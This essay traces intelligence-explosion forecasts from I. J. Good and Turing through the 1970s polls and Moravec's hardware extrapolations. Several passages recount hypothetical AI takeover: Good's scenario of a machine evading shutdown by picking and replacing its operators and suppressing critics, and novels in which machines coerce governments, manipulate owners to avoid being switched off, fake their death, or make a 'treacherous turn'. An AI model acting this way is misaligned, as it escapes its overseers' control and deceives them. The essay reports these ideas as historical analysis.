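# The expectation of an intelligence explosion: forecasts of machines smarter than their makers, from the 1970s to 2026

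## What does the prediction say?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) driven by AI systems themselves. Machines would design better machines, which would design still better ones, and within a short time they would far surpass human abilities. Scientists have forecast such an event since the middle of the twentieth century, often expecting it within a generation or so. They have usually also predicted that machines smarter than any person will exist, and that human society will then change beyond recognition.

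People still quote the argument as I. J. Good put it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than the best human engineers and could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make.

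Good defined the machine as one that excels at *every* intellectual activity, which by definition includes designing machines. The argument would also work for a machine that was brilliant at engineering but hopeless at poetry. No definition can settle how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and philosophers and economists still dispute whether an explosion follows.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that writers who quote the passage often leave out. The condition is odd because Good supposed that the machine itself would explain how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, yet a few pages later he allows that it might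 make the human race redundant. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good thought a million times that sum, one "megakeynes", might not be too high for an ultraintelligent machine, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

He also answered two objections. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His reply depends on that guess, and he gave no calculation for it. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design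 its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

### Three claims in one

At the end of the paper, Good wrote that it was more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way". These are separate claims about arrival, acceleration and transformation, and each could be true without the next.

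Machines smarter than their makers could arrive without progress speeding up. For example, a machine might outclass every engineer alive, but testing each new design might tie up all the available computers for a year. The machine could then have a thousand good ideas a day and still test only one design a year. The computers would be a *bottleneck*, an input that limits progress however fast everything else becomes. An editor's note printed with Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), makes the similar point that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

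Acceleration could also occur without transformation. A laboratory might make ten years' worth of AI progress in one year, but if hospitals required a decade of trials before using anything new on patients, medicine would continue at its old pace.

The chain can break in the other direction too, as Good himself saw. In the 1962 essay he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and for other work that needs a modest intelligence and an immense memory. He thought such machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trade anyway. That would be a transformation without any ultraintelligent machine. (In that case, he added, the main hope for an explosive development of the sciences would lie in specially bred men and women. He considered it odds-on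 that the ceiling did not exist.)

So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. A program that beats professors at mathematics is relevant to whether machines smarter than their makers will arrive, but it does not show that the next program will come sooner or that anyone's working life will change.

### The terms

Writers now mostly say *superintelligence* where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". They usually mean a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, which is slightly weaker than Good's definition because he required all of them. *Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, but surveys of experts define it in different ways, and the dates they report depend on the definition. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in Good's argument, in which AI systems produce better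 AI systems, which in turn produce still better ones. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

"Intelligence explosion" has two competing meanings. The more common one is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration doesn't have to go on forever. Ten years of progress in six months would count, even if AI research then returned to its old pace.

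Some economists reserve the term for something much stronger, growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth does not qualify. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. For that, the doublings themselves have to get shorter. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months. In symbols, let A be the level of technology and suppose that it grows in proportion to its own square:

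dA/dt = cA², which gives A(t) = A₀ / (1 − cA₀t)

Here A₀ is the starting level and c is a constant. As t approaches 1/(cA₀), the denominator goes to zero and A goes to infinity. No real quantity does this, so some physical limit would take over before that date and the equation would no longer apply.

Growth can be explosive in one sense without being explosive in the other. AI that steadily doubled in capability every week would be an explosion in the common sense but not in the economists' sense. If the first doubling instead took two hundred years and each later one took half as long as the one before, growth would reach infinity after four centuries, but for most of that time nobody would call it explosive. Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore doesn't show that a decade of progress cannot happen in six months. Good used the word in the looser, common sense. In a note to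 the 1962 essay he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected medicine, for instance, to make giant strides every month.

The *technological singularity* is a broader idea. It is the point beyond which, according to those who expect it, technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. An intelligence explosion is one proposed cause of it. Writers often treat the two terms as synonyms. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, for example, introduce Good's explosion in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and then remark that later authors have called it the singularity. This is unfortunate because a mechanism is different from a limit on foresight, and because the word "singularity" entered the discussion without any reference to thinking machines.

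### Before 1965

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In his 1958 memorial article, *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Both men would have known the technical meaning of the phrase. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the image suits unpredictability better than infinite growth. It is impossible to tell whether they meant it that precisely. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularised the word, observed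 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

Von Neumann came closer to Good's mechanism in his work on automata, abstract machines that can build other machines. He argued that above a critical size, this construction can become explosive if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. His colleague Arthur Burks published the work in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

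In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC Third Programme talk that the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates to 15 May 1951, Turing warned that a thinking machine might turn out cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" People might stay in charge, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought the species would still be humbled. In another BBC talk of about the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip our feeble powers. The machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage we should expect them to take control. Good later added the idea that machines would design better machines, which Turing's forecast did not rely on.

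Good seems to have had the idea early. In notes from 1962, he traced it to a book review he published in 1951, the year of Turing's talks. By the end of the decade he was putting numbers on it. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He expected the machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

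Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who collected many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the timetable from the same lecture. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Three years later he named a single year, 1978, and a cost of about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In 1962 he argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more would probably produce the intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage on top of that would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and far more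 economical design.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, wrote in 1966 that once there were programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", but he did not say when. He expected consciousness and intuition, or at least the phenomena that go by those names, to appear along the way.

### Dates and tests

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation, few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. A generation is about 20 to 30 years, so the deadline for this forecast fell between 1987 and 1997. That is imprecise, but it is definite enough to check. In 1961, according to Muehlhauser, Minsky had said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and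 lived until 2016, but because he said only that machines "may" surpass us, no outcome could have proved him wrong.

To judge a forecast, one needs a deadline and a way to test whether it came true. Turing made one forecast with both in his broadcast talk of May 1951. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering. Examiners with a teleprinter could have tested this in 2000. He also said that the danger of machines out-thinking people, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, a deadline too distant for anyone who heard the broadcast to see the forecast fail.

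Some predictions also lack a test. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people have applied their minds to. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, and it is hard to see what observation would have proved him wrong. In the same talk, however, Simon made a testable forecast, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. No computer had won the title by 1967.

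By this standard, Good's 1965 forecast is partly sound. His claim about when the machine would arrive has a deadline, the end of the twentieth century, and a test so strict that no machine in 2000 came close to passing it. But he said only that success was more probable than not, so this single miss counts against him without refuting him. Someone who gives events a 60 per cent chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. A long run of misses by people using similar reasoning would count for much more. His other two claims are harder to check. In 1965 he gave no figure for how fast the explosion would go, and he called the transformation unimaginable without describing anything specific to look for.

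## What was predicted in the 1970s?

By 1970 several of the early forecasts were nearing their deadlines. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Herbert Simon had written in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but Simon may have meant something weaker. Muehlhauser found that, in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving machines and dealing with customers face to face. Minsky's 1967 forecast, "within a generation", had more time left.

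Writers who took up the prediction in the following decade mostly kept Good's argument but either changed the date or stopped giving a useful one.

### Good's new date

In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected one within a few decades, and Muehlhauser quotes his figure as "c. 1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than his 1962 guess. No such machine appeared between 1984 and 2004, the range he gave.

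Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and used the history of the earlier ones as a guide to the rest. He also discussed a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between nations. The paper's discussion of danger is now more interesting. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collected the main passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

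Good doubted that people could keep control by switching off the power, as Turing had suggested. He thought the machine could gradually get around this. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs and advising that they be paid well, and then replace them with robots. It could encourage the public to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and later imprison or execute them if necessary. The scenario depends on the machine acting to keep itself running and on people following its advice, but very little of it requires force. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians.

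He argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He proposed an association for this purpose, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards.

Good also asked how bad it would be if the machines replaced us. If machines cannot be conscious, a world of machines would carry on in a complex way with nobody there to be interested in it. Good called this a "zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero. He preferred it to many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought their utility was negative. A decent human future would have a utility above zero, so by Good's own accounting, replacing it with a zombie world would be a loss.

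### Minsky in *Life*

Many more people read the prediction in *Life* magazine than in Good's paper. In November 1970 the magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself at fantastic speed and reach genius level within a few months, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". The quoted forecast put the machine's arrival between 1973 and 1978, and the intelligence explosion within about a year after that.

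Minsky denied having said it. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that it described demonstrations that never took place, because his team was changing computer systems during the visit. Muehlhauser, who gathered these denials, also points out errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the Moon for months without direction from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

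The denial is credible, although Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. But it doesn't show that Minsky was a cautious forecaster. In the 1997 interview, he recalled agreeing with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981. Nobody disputes that Minsky wrote "within a generation" in 1967. Darrach also claimed that other researchers found Minsky's timetable wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years instead. Given the rest of the article, this is weak evidence of what they thought.

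### Missing ideas or missing hardware

McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. He had given the same range in April 1972. His reason was that some fundamental discoveries were still missing and that probably nobody had even identified the fundamental problems yet. But he had no doubt about the eventual outcome. His memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) begins by claiming that it will ultimately be possible to make artificial intelligences that can do any intellectual task humans can do, only faster and more reliably.

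McCarthy also expected a kind of acceleration. He thought it quite unlikely that robots and people would ever live as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computers. This mechanism is simpler than Good's because it requires only that engineers keep building faster hardware, not that the machine design its successor. Its effect would also be smaller, since intelligence would jump with each new generation of computers but nothing would make the generations come closer together.

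Moravec, a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory in the 1970s, argued instead that AI programs were feeble mainly because computers were far too weak compared with brains. He made this case in essays from the second half of the decade. Computing power was growing steadily, so it was possible to estimate when computers would be powerful enough. In a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of something like human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

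Forecasting depends on whether the main shortage was hardware, as Moravec thought, or ideas, as McCarthy thought. If Moravec was right, one can extend the hardware trend and read off a date, but if McCarthy was right, this method fails because nobody knows how far off the missing discoveries are. If both were partly right, the trend gives the earliest date at which the hardware will suffice, but not when the programs will be ready.

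Moravec saw intelligent machines as successors to the human race and favoured building them. In a passage from his 1988 book that lukeprog quotes, he conceded that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with us and would threaten our existence. He recommended building them anyway, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that stood still. His argument assumes that a culture of machines would count as our culture surviving, which Good was unsure about when he described his zombie world.

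### The machine in fiction

Novelists, meanwhile, had worked out in some detail how a machine might surpass its makers. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), released as the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970, the United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The machines begin by exchanging elementary mathematics and soon reach results no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The linked machines then rule the world and promise to end war and famine in return for obedience.

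In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), HARLIE is a machine owned by a company that may switch it off because it makes no money. HARLIE gets into other computers over the telephone lines. To stay switched on, it designs a vastly larger machine, the G.O.D., or Graphic Omniscient Device, and persuades the company to build it. By the end, the psychologist who has been bringing HARLIE up has reason to think that it was managing the humans all along. Of these novels, this is perhaps the closest to Good's idea, since a machine designs a greater machine.

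Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins with a program that can only learn to break into computers and copy itself to them. P-1 then works out how to improve its own intelligence. It protects itself, acquires more computing resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret before turning on people. lukeprog reads the novel as an early statement of two ideas that became central to later non-fiction. One is that a machine with almost any goal will try to survive and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. The other is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves harmlessly while it is weak and stops doing so once it is strong enough.

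Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. GOLEM XIV is the latest in a long series of American military computers. It loses interest in strategy, refuses to plan wars and lectures its makers on how badly evolution designed them. It says that a mind grows by climbing through separate levels, each incomprehensible from the one below. It never conquers anyone, and eventually it falls silent. Of these four books, Lem's comes closest to the idea of a singularity as a limit on foresight. Julius Lukasiewicz made a similar point in non-fiction in 1974, writing that a merely intelligent man could hardly expect to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device (the passage is reprinted by lukeprog).

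Novels are not evidence that any of this will happen, because a novelist needs conflict and an obedient machine provides little. But some of the plots, such as the arms race in *Colossus*, rest on reasoning that one can assess separately. In the same year C. M. Cade argued in a non-fiction book that a nation with a superhuman machine would face a dilemma. If it restricted the machine's information, it would get poor advice, and if it did not, it would in effect hand over the government to the machine. Any nation that handed over its government would quickly dominate the rest, so sooner or later one would do it.

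McCarthy rejected much of the science fiction picture in 1972. He thought machines were unlikely to develop human-like desires for freedom or power, because somebody would have to take the trouble to program them in. This is a fair reply to stories about robots that resent their masters, but not to *P-1*, where the machine seeks power only as a means to other things. McCarthy himself saw this problem in one case. If people built a self-improving system without understanding the improvements, and its task was to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He thought the systems of the time were too primitive for this to be dangerous.

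### What the critics denied

Some well-known critics of the period thought that a machine smarter than its makers was far off, or that people should not want one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for RAND, an American research institute, and expanded the report into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers were trying to write intelligence down as explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that human intelligence does not work that way. He thought that people see at once what matters in a situation because they have bodies and have spent their lives among other people, and that no list of facts could replace this.

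Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's 1965 report was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He notes that Dreyfus often said a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running the kind of program then in use. Read that way, Dreyfus showed that the field was using the wrong methods, and a different kind of program could succeed without refuting him.

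Researchers were aware of the difficulty. Donald Michie directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had broken codes with Good during the war. Michie (1973) argued in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that guiding Apollo to the Moon was an easier problem for a computer than walking to the tobacconist and back. Simple equations described everything in the Apollo computer's world, and programmers had written routines in advance for all the probable situations. On the way to the tobacconist, the door may be locked, the stairs may be blocked, and there are other people about. Michie wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at such tasks but has practised them for so long that they seem simple.

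The British government's scientific funders asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists, including Michie. Lighthill considered industrial automation and computer studies of the brain worthwhile, but he denied that the work between them, which he called building robots, formed a science connecting the two. He wanted the money for that work to go elsewhere. According to one standard account, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of his survey.

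Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead. If there are ten choices at each step, a ten-step plan has ten billion variants, and a machine ten times faster can look only one step further. The same arithmetic threatens Good's argument. If intelligence were mostly this kind of search, each generation of machines would have to be many times more powerful than the last to be slightly cleverer, and the intelligence explosion would die out.

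Michie agreed that the combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle in his field, but he thought that knowledge could overcome it. One of his examples was DENDRAL, a program that identifies chemical compounds. For one ether there are 11,428,365 conceivable molecular structures. The program used stored chemical theory and a mass spectrum to cut these to 22,366, and measuring the number of methyl groups then left only one. Another example was a puzzle of McCarthy's, which asks whether thirty-one dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. Trial and error is hopeless, but the two missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one white and one black square, so the answer is no. Michie admitted, however, that people had supplied the knowledge. A self-improving machine would need to be good at inventing ways of looking at a problem that make it easy,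 and at generalising from experience. No program could yet do the first, and the second, which Michie considered central to intelligence, was the ability that researchers understood least.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a different objection. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions call for wisdom and compassion, and that people should not give them to machines however capable the machines become. If he was right, people should refuse the transformation of society even if the machines worked perfectly, so his position does not depend on any forecast. He also accused his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question the effect of their work on humanity. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) notes that McCarthy and Michie both wrote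 reviews defending the field.

None of these three critics focused on acceleration, so Good's claim that a human-level machine would lead to an intelligence explosion went largely unexamined.

### How many researchers expected it?

So far the evidence has been about a handful of talkative people. Fortunately, there is also a poll. Michie published answers from 1972 by sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the spread:

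| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all the respondents expected to wait for more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27 per cent.)

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts sixty-three answers to the 1972 poll, with a median of fifty years. Most of the later surveys she compared it with had medians of thirty to forty years, so the 1972 researchers, if anything, expected a longer wait than their successors. The form seems to have offered only five options, and someone who expected to wait thirty-five years may have ticked fifty. Even so, the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in early AI expected success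 within twenty years. That reputation comes largely from published statements, and people who expect something dramatic are more likely to publish. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. No machine could do nearly all intellectual work as well as an adult by the end of 2022, so only the 42 per cent who expected it to take more than fifty years could still be right.

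Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Others evidently shared I. J. Good's worry, though a takeover need not involve an intelligence explosion. The published results give a fair sample of opinion in 1972 on when machines would reach human level, but they include no question about how fast machines would improve after that.

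Grace found that a second survey from the period, sometimes counted separately in compilations of old forecasts, was Michie's poll. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) had reprinted Michie's data alongside its own Delphi study. In a Delphi study, a method RAND invented, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. This is meant to let them learn from one another without the loudest or most senior person deciding the result, but they may converge because they do not want to disagree with the group. RAND's best-known early example, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), dealt with long-range forecasting in general.

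Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, applied the method to products. They divided AI into areas, imagined products that might come out of each, and asked experts when a prototype and a commercial version would appear. They also asked whether each application and its effects on society were possible and desirable. This is a better design than a single question about human-level intelligence, because products arrive at different times and people can check the early forecasts before the later ones fall due. Firschein and colleagues started from the view that machines were "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. They wanted to study the effects of AI on society because computers were becoming more influential, whether or not anyone built an ultraintelligent machine.

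A meeting that Michie organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972 was probably the nearest thing to the association Good had wanted. Ten men attended, including McCarthy, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Powell has reconstructed the meeting from the archives. Michie included Good's 1965 paper in the readings and gave the participants two copies of his questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. They listed dangers including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They also expected benefits, including an overwhelming contribution to science. They could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies".

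Then they signed a statement that recommended no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell considers their claim that it was too early to speculate disingenuous, since they had just spent several days speculating, and she suggests they made it partly because Lighthill's survey threatened Michie's funding. That may be true of Michie, but McCarthy's position was at least consistent. He thought policy could wait until people understood AI well enough to build it, because by then they would know much more about the consequences and could ask the machine. Good's 1970 argument is the natural reply. If a machine could go from human level to far beyond it in a short time, people might have very little time to act once they knew enough. So the disagreement about when to prepare was partly about acceleration, the one claim the poll had left out.

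The evidence suggests that most researchers close to the field in 1972 expected human-level machines eventually, and more than half expected them within fifty years. A minority confidently forecast them within ten or twenty years, and the few who described what would happen next, such as Good and McCarthy, described different mechanisms. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, remembered the AI laboratory at MIT in 1974 as growing explosively, and thought then that general-purpose intelligence might not be far off. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked more difficult and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. Michie tried to arrange another conference on the social implications in 1974, 1975 and 1976,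 but could not find enough money or enough people who wanted to come.

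## How were later dates calculated, and did they come true?

Most of the well-known forecasts after the 1970s rest on the kind of calculation that Moravec began as a graduate student. It extrapolates the falling price of computing power to estimate the year in which a machine as powerful as a human brain will become affordable. He worked on it for about twenty-five years, and the ways he changed his mind help explain it.

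### From a retina to a date

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his first estimate, in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and came to roughly a trillion (10¹²) operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. Nobody tried this, and by the end of the decade he was hoping for a supercomputer that powerful in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he thought even that unlikely, so he worked out when such hardware would be cheap enough for a personal computer.

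For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started instead from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose function researchers understand fairly well. It detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do, so one can count the instructions those programs need. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the fullest version of the calculation. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions per point. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.

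10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain

In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10¹³. So his estimate rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. The date hardly moved between the two books, because computing power had been getting cheaper faster than he expected. In the preface to the later book, he describes the 1988 forecast as human-like performance in a personal computer in forty years, or about 2028. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach the new, higher estimate before 2030.

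Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, though only for chess. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the estimate consistent with the match. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. The estimate also assumes very efficient programs. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one.

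To get a date, one also needs a starting point and a rate. In Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, the example of a cheap computer is Apple's new laptop of 1999, which cost $1,600 and managed more than 500 million instructions per second. If a brain performs B operations per second and the computing power that this money buys doubles every D years, then

year = 1999 + D × log₂(B / 500,000,000)

For B = 10¹⁴, the laptop was too slow by a factor of 200,000, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The choice of rate matters a good deal, and so does the brain estimate:

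| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2007 | 2010 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2025 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2027 | 2040 | 2054 |

A thousandfold change in the brain estimate is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It therefore moves the date by ten years in the first column, fifteen in the second and twenty in the third. The method is attractive because a forecaster can be wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand and still get the decade nearly right. However, the dates in the table range from 2007 to 2054, and estimates of the brain differed by more than a factor of a thousand. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that they might be short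 by a factor of ten billion. Those views differ by about 23 doublings, or about 35 years at 18 months each.

Hardware has improved roughly as Moravec expected. In *Mind Children* he predicted a ten-million-dollar supercomputer capable of 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and Virginia Tech built one in 2004 for about six million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,599, almost exactly that laptop's price, with a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations per second. At face value, this means that speed doubled every 16 months and nearly reached Moravec's 10¹⁴ several years before his deadline. But the comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because the card reaches its peak only on calculations that it can split into thousands of parallel parts, its operations are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, and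 its price excludes the computer it needs to run.

### What the calculation leaves out

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and the formula doesn't include the time it takes to write or train one. But Moravec held that slow hardware had been the main obstacle to better programs. He pointed out that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about one million instructions per second. On this view, the failures of early AI were weak evidence that the problem was hard. When the power available to researchers began to double every year in the 1990s, machines started to recognise speech and drive across the country.

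This explains well why AI was disappointing before 1990, but it doesn't answer McCarthy's point that ideas were missing too. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish between "grind", which takes labour and money, and insight. People are fairly good at forecasting grind, but insight is much harder to forecast. Nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, even though mathematicians know exactly what the proof has to establish. A forecast based on hardware alone therefore needs a separate argument that no insights are missing, which Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often omit.

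The calculation also estimates the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and producing one may take much more. Moravec recognized this, and expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. If the training computer has to be cheap too, that factor of a thousand requires about ten more doublings.

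Moravec's method was too pessimistic in assuming that the computer had to be cheap. He reasoned that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. That would be true if the machine could do only one person's work, but a company that can sell the use of many copies has a reason to spend far more. Companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model.

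In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with computers running 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He allowed about twenty years for this after the hardware became affordable. It is too early to judge the forecast.

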